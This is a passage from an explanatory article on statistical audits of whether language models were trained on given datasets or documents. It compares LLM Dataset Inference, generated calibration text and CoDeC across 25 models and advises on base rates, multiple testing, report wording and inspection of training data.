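4. Divide the count by the number of texts. A score above 80% means "used", a score below 60% means "not used", and anything in between is uncertain.

Added context helps a model with unfamiliar text, by showing what format and vocabulary to expect, but disrupts its recall of memorized text. CoDeC relies on this difference, as does the text-only method of Lau and colleagues.

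Across 13 models, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. But the unseen datasets included newly published benchmarks, a computer's system log and messages from a company chat, which differ from the training text in much more than whether the model was trained on them. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. They warn that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data, since training on closely related data can also produce one.

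### Results on 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues audited both the training split and a held-out split of each dataset. These are the numbers of correct verdicts, with CoDeC's uncertain results counted as incorrect:

| Models | Data | LLM Dataset Inference | Generated calibration text | CoDeC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 Pythia models | Four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
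| 3 OLMo 2 models | Three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| 7 medical models | Two sets of exam questions | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| 11 Polish models | Fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| All 25 | | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |
| Always answering "not used" | | 96 of 144 | 28 of 47 | 96 of 144 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's scoring of each verdict. In 220 of the 335 cases the model had not been trained on the data, so always answering "not used" would have been right more often than the three methods combined. Only LLM Dataset Inference did better than that, and only slightly.

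#### LLM Dataset Inference

The method did best on the Pile, where the held-out text is a random sample from the same source. With 2,000 documents per dataset, it made no false accusations and detected three of the four training sets on all four Pythia models. It missed the fourth set, Common Crawl web pages, on every model, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00. The paper's text doesn't mention these misses and states that the method distinguished training from test data at all model sizes.

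The misses may have come from how Zarzecki and colleagues set up the method. They describe using the same four membership scores as for the generated-text method, while Maini and colleagues originally combined 52. They also fitted the weights on only 250 texts from each side. Web pages are so varied that a small sample may not show which scores reveal membership.

The method correctly detected that OLMo 2 had trained on the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it returned "used" for the training splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, on all three models, although none had trained on either. The calibration data were the benchmarks' own test splits. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the splits differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that this difference, not training, led to the false verdicts.

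The Polish models provide better evidence for this explanation. Developers use alignment data late in training to teach a model which answers people prefer. The method returned "used" for one alignment dataset on all 11 Polish models, but the paper's scoring implies that only three had trained on it. Five of the eight wrong verdicts were on base models, which had not yet reached that stage of training. The difference between the splits was therefore enough to produce a "used" verdict, so the three correct verdicts are not evidence that the method detected training.

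The method also missed most of the fine-tuning data. It found the training questions of MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset, in four of seven models, and those of MedQA-USMLE in none. For the Polish models' two instruction datasets, it detected use in only one of 12 cases. The scores there must have carried almost no signal. Zarzecki and colleagues blame the small splits, of about 1,600 and 1,150 examples, but even if 250 of the 1,150 were used to fit the weights, the remaining 900 on each side would be enough to detect a score with an AUC of 0.53 four times out of five.

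A difference in format is another possible cause. In a separate experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*) trained OLMo 2 on the LaTeX source of scientific papers, then scored text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The trace was only 35% as strong on the PDF text as on the LaTeX source. An auditor who formats questions and answers differently from the developer could lose part of the signal in the same way.

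Altogether, LLM Dataset Inference detected 23 of the 48 datasets the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 they had not trained on. A verdict of "used" was therefore right in 23 of 37 cases, or 62%.

#### Generated calibration text

On the Pythia models, this method missed all 16 training sets. It returned "used" only four times, each time for forum posts from Hacker News that were not in the training data.

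The generator had too little text to learn from, about 2,000 documents per dataset. Its output was so unlike the real text that a classifier without access to the target model separated the two with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, which left little room for membership scores to improve it. But adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.93 for the unseen Hacker News posts, a larger increase than for the posts in the training data. The scores probably reflected the difference between human and generated text, a weakness of the method noted earlier.

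Zarzecki and colleagues then used the calibration text released by Zhao and colleagues, whose generator had trained on nearly all of each Pile subset. The text-only classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 of 32. The method no longer made any false accusations, but it still detected only 7 of 16 training sets. It missed Common Crawl and Stack Exchange, a collection of questions and answers, on every model.

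Zhao and colleagues had reported no errors on the Pile. Zarzecki and colleagues may have got different results partly because they always clipped outliers at 2.5% at each end instead of adjusting the share to each model size. The method's 13 correct verdicts out of 15 on OLMo 2 are limited evidence that it detects training data, because 12 were for data the models had not used. It detected the GSM8K training questions in only one of three models.

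#### CoDeC's verdicts

CoDeC returned "used" for all 32 Pythia datasets, so it was wrong about the 16 that were held out of training. On Common Crawl, the scores were 86% to 88% for the training text and 84% to 86% for the unseen text. A model that has learned what web pages look like gains little from seeing another one, whether or not it trained on that page.

On OLMo 2, the scores depended heavily on model size. All three models tested had trained on the GSM8K training questions, but their scores for those questions were 86% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 56% for 7 billion and 17% for 13 billion. Zawalski and colleagues also observed lower scores in larger models, which they attribute to less reliance on memorization. The scores of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, are instead too high. They are above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning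 makes it tend to end a text or start a dialogue.

Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models' scores on the same dataset, including one model too old to have seen it. An unusually high score for one model then deserves a closer look. Zarzecki and colleagues agree that CoDeC is useful for such comparisons, but not for certifying whether a developer used a particular split.

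Zarzecki and colleagues also audited open models from commercial developers, whose training data are not fully known. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family in which LLM Dataset Inference did not flag the GSM8K training questions, and its CoDeC scores were lower than those of other families. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those questions. The lack of a flag is weak evidence, because LLM Dataset Inference missed more than half of the datasets used for training in the main study.

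### What a "used" verdict is worth

The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the developer did not use the dataset. The chance that an accusation is correct also depends on how often audited developers have used the dataset in question.

Suppose 1,000 data owners accuse developers of using their datasets, and 100 of them are right. An audit with a power of 80% detects use in 80 of those cases. With a cut-off of 0.1, it also returns "used" in 90 of the 900 cases where the developer did not use the data. So only 80 of the 170 "used" verdicts, or 47%, are correct.

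| Share of accusations that are true | Correct "used" verdicts, cut-off 0.1 | Correct "used" verdicts, cut-off 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 47% | 90% |
| 30% | 77% | 97% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% |

The table assumes 80% power throughout. To keep that power at the stricter cut-off, the auditor needs about 2.2 times as much data. With the original amount of data, power drops to about 42%, and 82% of "used" verdicts are correct when 10% of accusations are true.

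These figures also assume that the calibration set matches the query dataset. If 10% of accusations are true and an audit makes errors as often as LLM Dataset Inference did in the 2026 study, only about 27% of its "used" verdicts are correct. The 27% is only an illustration because the study audited the same few datasets on many models, so its errors are not independent.

#### Accusations about single documents

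Base rates matter even more when the auditor searches a large collection for individual documents. Banaei and colleagues randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, then repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own, which was a better reference model than any real auditor would have because it had trained on the same data apart from the replaced passages.

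At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. At these rates, if the model trained on half of the documents under audit, 79% of the flagged documents are ones it trained on. That share falls to 17% if the model trained on 5% of the documents, and to 0.8% if it trained on 0.2%.

Pooling matched pairs works much better. In the same experiment, 13 pairs were enough to detect use 80% of the time at a significance level of 0.05. The auditor would need 87 pairs if the reference model were the developer's checkpoint from before that stage of training, which is a weaker reference model.

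The calibration set must match the dataset being audited, though. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts, and the model had not been trained on either, the test wrongly returned "used" in more than 99.9% of trials. Most of the text inserted into the training data was scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting other papers too. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for unseen papers, and training on a paper itself raised it by only a further 0.023. A reference model cannot remove the effect of related papers if it was not trained on them either.

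Banaei and colleagues propose that anyone making claims about single documents should report two figures that an AUC alone does not give: the detection rate at a low false positive rate, and the share of flagged documents that are members at a stated base rate.

#### Testing many datasets

Twenty independent tests of unused datasets at a cut-off of 0.1 have an 88% chance of producing at least one false positive. The same applies to an author who tests one book on 20 models, or tries 20 membership scores and reports the best. (If the tests share data, the exact probability is different.)

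The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which here lowers the cut-off to 0.1/20 = 0.005. Niu and colleagues point out that this can miss a collection in which many documents each carry weak evidence. Pooling the documents and running one test is a better way to decide whether a developer used a collection at all.

To list the particular documents used in training, Niu and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the documents with the k smallest p-values. If the p-values are valid and meet the procedure's conditions on dependence, the expected share of flagged documents that were not used in training is at most q.

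Suppose an author tests 20 books with q = 0.1. The limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the second smallest, 0.015 for the third, and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012, and all the others are above 0.1, the procedure flags three books. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

The procedure can't make up for a lack of evidence about individual documents. Banaei and colleagues applied it with q = 0.05 to their comparison with the nearly identical model, and it identified no members even when half of the documents were members.

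### What a sound report contains

Regulators have begun to ask for tests of this kind. In draft guidelines on anonymization from July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, calls for testing whether anyone could re-identify people in data or AI models, and describes membership inference as one of the risks. In a 2024 opinion, the Board expects developers to document who tested a model, when, how and with what results. It also cautions that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried.

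In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) object that neither document explains how to show that a test works. They want auditors to treat these tests like laboratory measurements and validate them first on cases where the answer is known. That would show the smallest trace a test can detect, whether it tends to err in one direction, and how uncertain its results are. They also recommend that the people running the test be independent of the decision to release the model.

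For a dataset audit, much of this fits on one page. The departed hospital's report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Did the consortium train its current model on these 1,000 scans, one from each of 1,000 patients? |
| Access | The model's confidence in the true label |
| Calibration set | 1,000 scans that another hospital made after the model was finished, with no patients in common |
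| Check of the calibration set | A classifier that saw only the images told the two sets apart with an AUC of 0.58 |
| Test, fixed in advance | One-sided t-test on mean confidence, with a cut-off of 0.01 |
| Result | Mean confidence 0.012 higher on the departed hospital's scans (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021), p = 0.004 |
| Unseen controls | The same audit on unseen scans from ten other hospitals; four had a difference of at least 0.012 |
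| Power | 80% for a difference of 0.014 |
| Verdict | Cannot tell |

Although the p-value is well below the cut-off, it does not show that the consortium used the scans, because unseen scans from four of the ten other hospitals produced a difference at least as large. The departed hospital's difference ranks fifth of 11, which would be unremarkable if the consortium had never used its scans.

The report should give the size of the difference because a p-value also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 passages on each side, a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.013, and a slight mismatch between the sets could easily cause a difference that small. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of scans, so a mismatch can put the whole interval in the wrong place.

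To state the audit's power, the auditor has to know how strong a trace to expect. The best evidence comes from a similar model with known training data, or from data the developer admits using. If neither is available, the report can state the weakest trace the audit would have detected. In the hospital's case, this is a score with an AUC of 0.54 if the consortium used all the scans, or 0.58 if it used half.

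An average can also hide a few patients whose scans the model has memorized. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 training records, one flag is expected by chance, so a handful of exposed patients might not stand out. If the concern is patient privacy, the report should include results for the most vulnerable scans as well as the average.

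#### Wording the verdict

| Verdict | When to give it | Suggested wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Used" | The p-value is below the cut-off, the difference is in the expected direction, and the unseen controls show nothing similar | "The results are evidence that the developer trained on this dataset or on copies of it. A difference this large would be rare if the developer had not used the data and the calibration set is a fair match." |
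| "No evidence of use" | The p-value is above the cut-off, the calibration set passed its checks, and the power was high | "The audit did not detect use. It had an 80% chance of detecting a trace of the stated size, and does not rule out a weaker one." |
| "Cannot tell" | The calibration set failed a check, unseen controls also came out as "used", or the power was low | "The audit cannot distinguish use of the dataset from other explanations." It should then name the problem. |

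The middle verdict is the easiest to mistake for proof that the developer did not use the data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a separate test for non-use, PRISM, which compares rankings of token probabilities and needs no held-out data.

An interval makes a verdict of "no evidence of use" more informative. Suppose the hospital's scans average 0.002 higher than the calibration scans, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.011, and the controls show no problem. If scans that the consortium certainly used average 0.03 higher than unseen ones, the upper end of the interval corresponds to training on just over a third of the hospital's scans. The auditor can then report that the consortium probably did not train on most of the scans but may have trained on a quarter of them.

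### Inspecting the training data instead

An arbiter who can search the training data may not need a statistical audit. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note that the 2025 decision in the US copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's own admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behavior. They conclude that membership inference alone is not sufficient evidence in copyright disputes, partly because a developer could paraphrase the text before training.

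Developers often refuse access to their training data to protect trade secrets or people's privacy. *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a way around this, which the nonprofit OpenMined tried with the AI research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI held a private dataset of over 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator wanted to know whether it contained information about three biological agents, chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

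The evaluator never saw the real documents, and instead used mock data with the same structure to write and test a search program. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents, and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

The search flagged about 60 documents, but it made errors. A search for "subtilis", part of the name of a soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. The figures were 57% and 21% for "influenza", and 60% and 11% for "RSV", a respiratory virus.

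These errors came from a keyword search for a topic. Looking for a particular book or article is easier, because the auditor can search for long runs of identical words. Banaei and colleagues did this before their experiment to make sure that OLMo 2 had not already trained on their documents. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of its public training data for matches of at least 40 words, and removed 156 documents that matched. Such a search can still miss shorter matches and paraphrases, but a difference in style or date can't cause a false match. A match also shows the auditor exactly which text the training data contain.

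The arbiter still has to establish that the developer supplied the complete training data. OpenMined lists this as a problem for future work, along with proving that the agreed program actually ran. A statistical audit can help because it tests the finished model instead of the files the developer chose to provide. If a writer's books are missing from those files but a well-controlled audit indicates that the model was trained on them, the arbiter has grounds to demand the developer's download records and earlier versions of the dataset.
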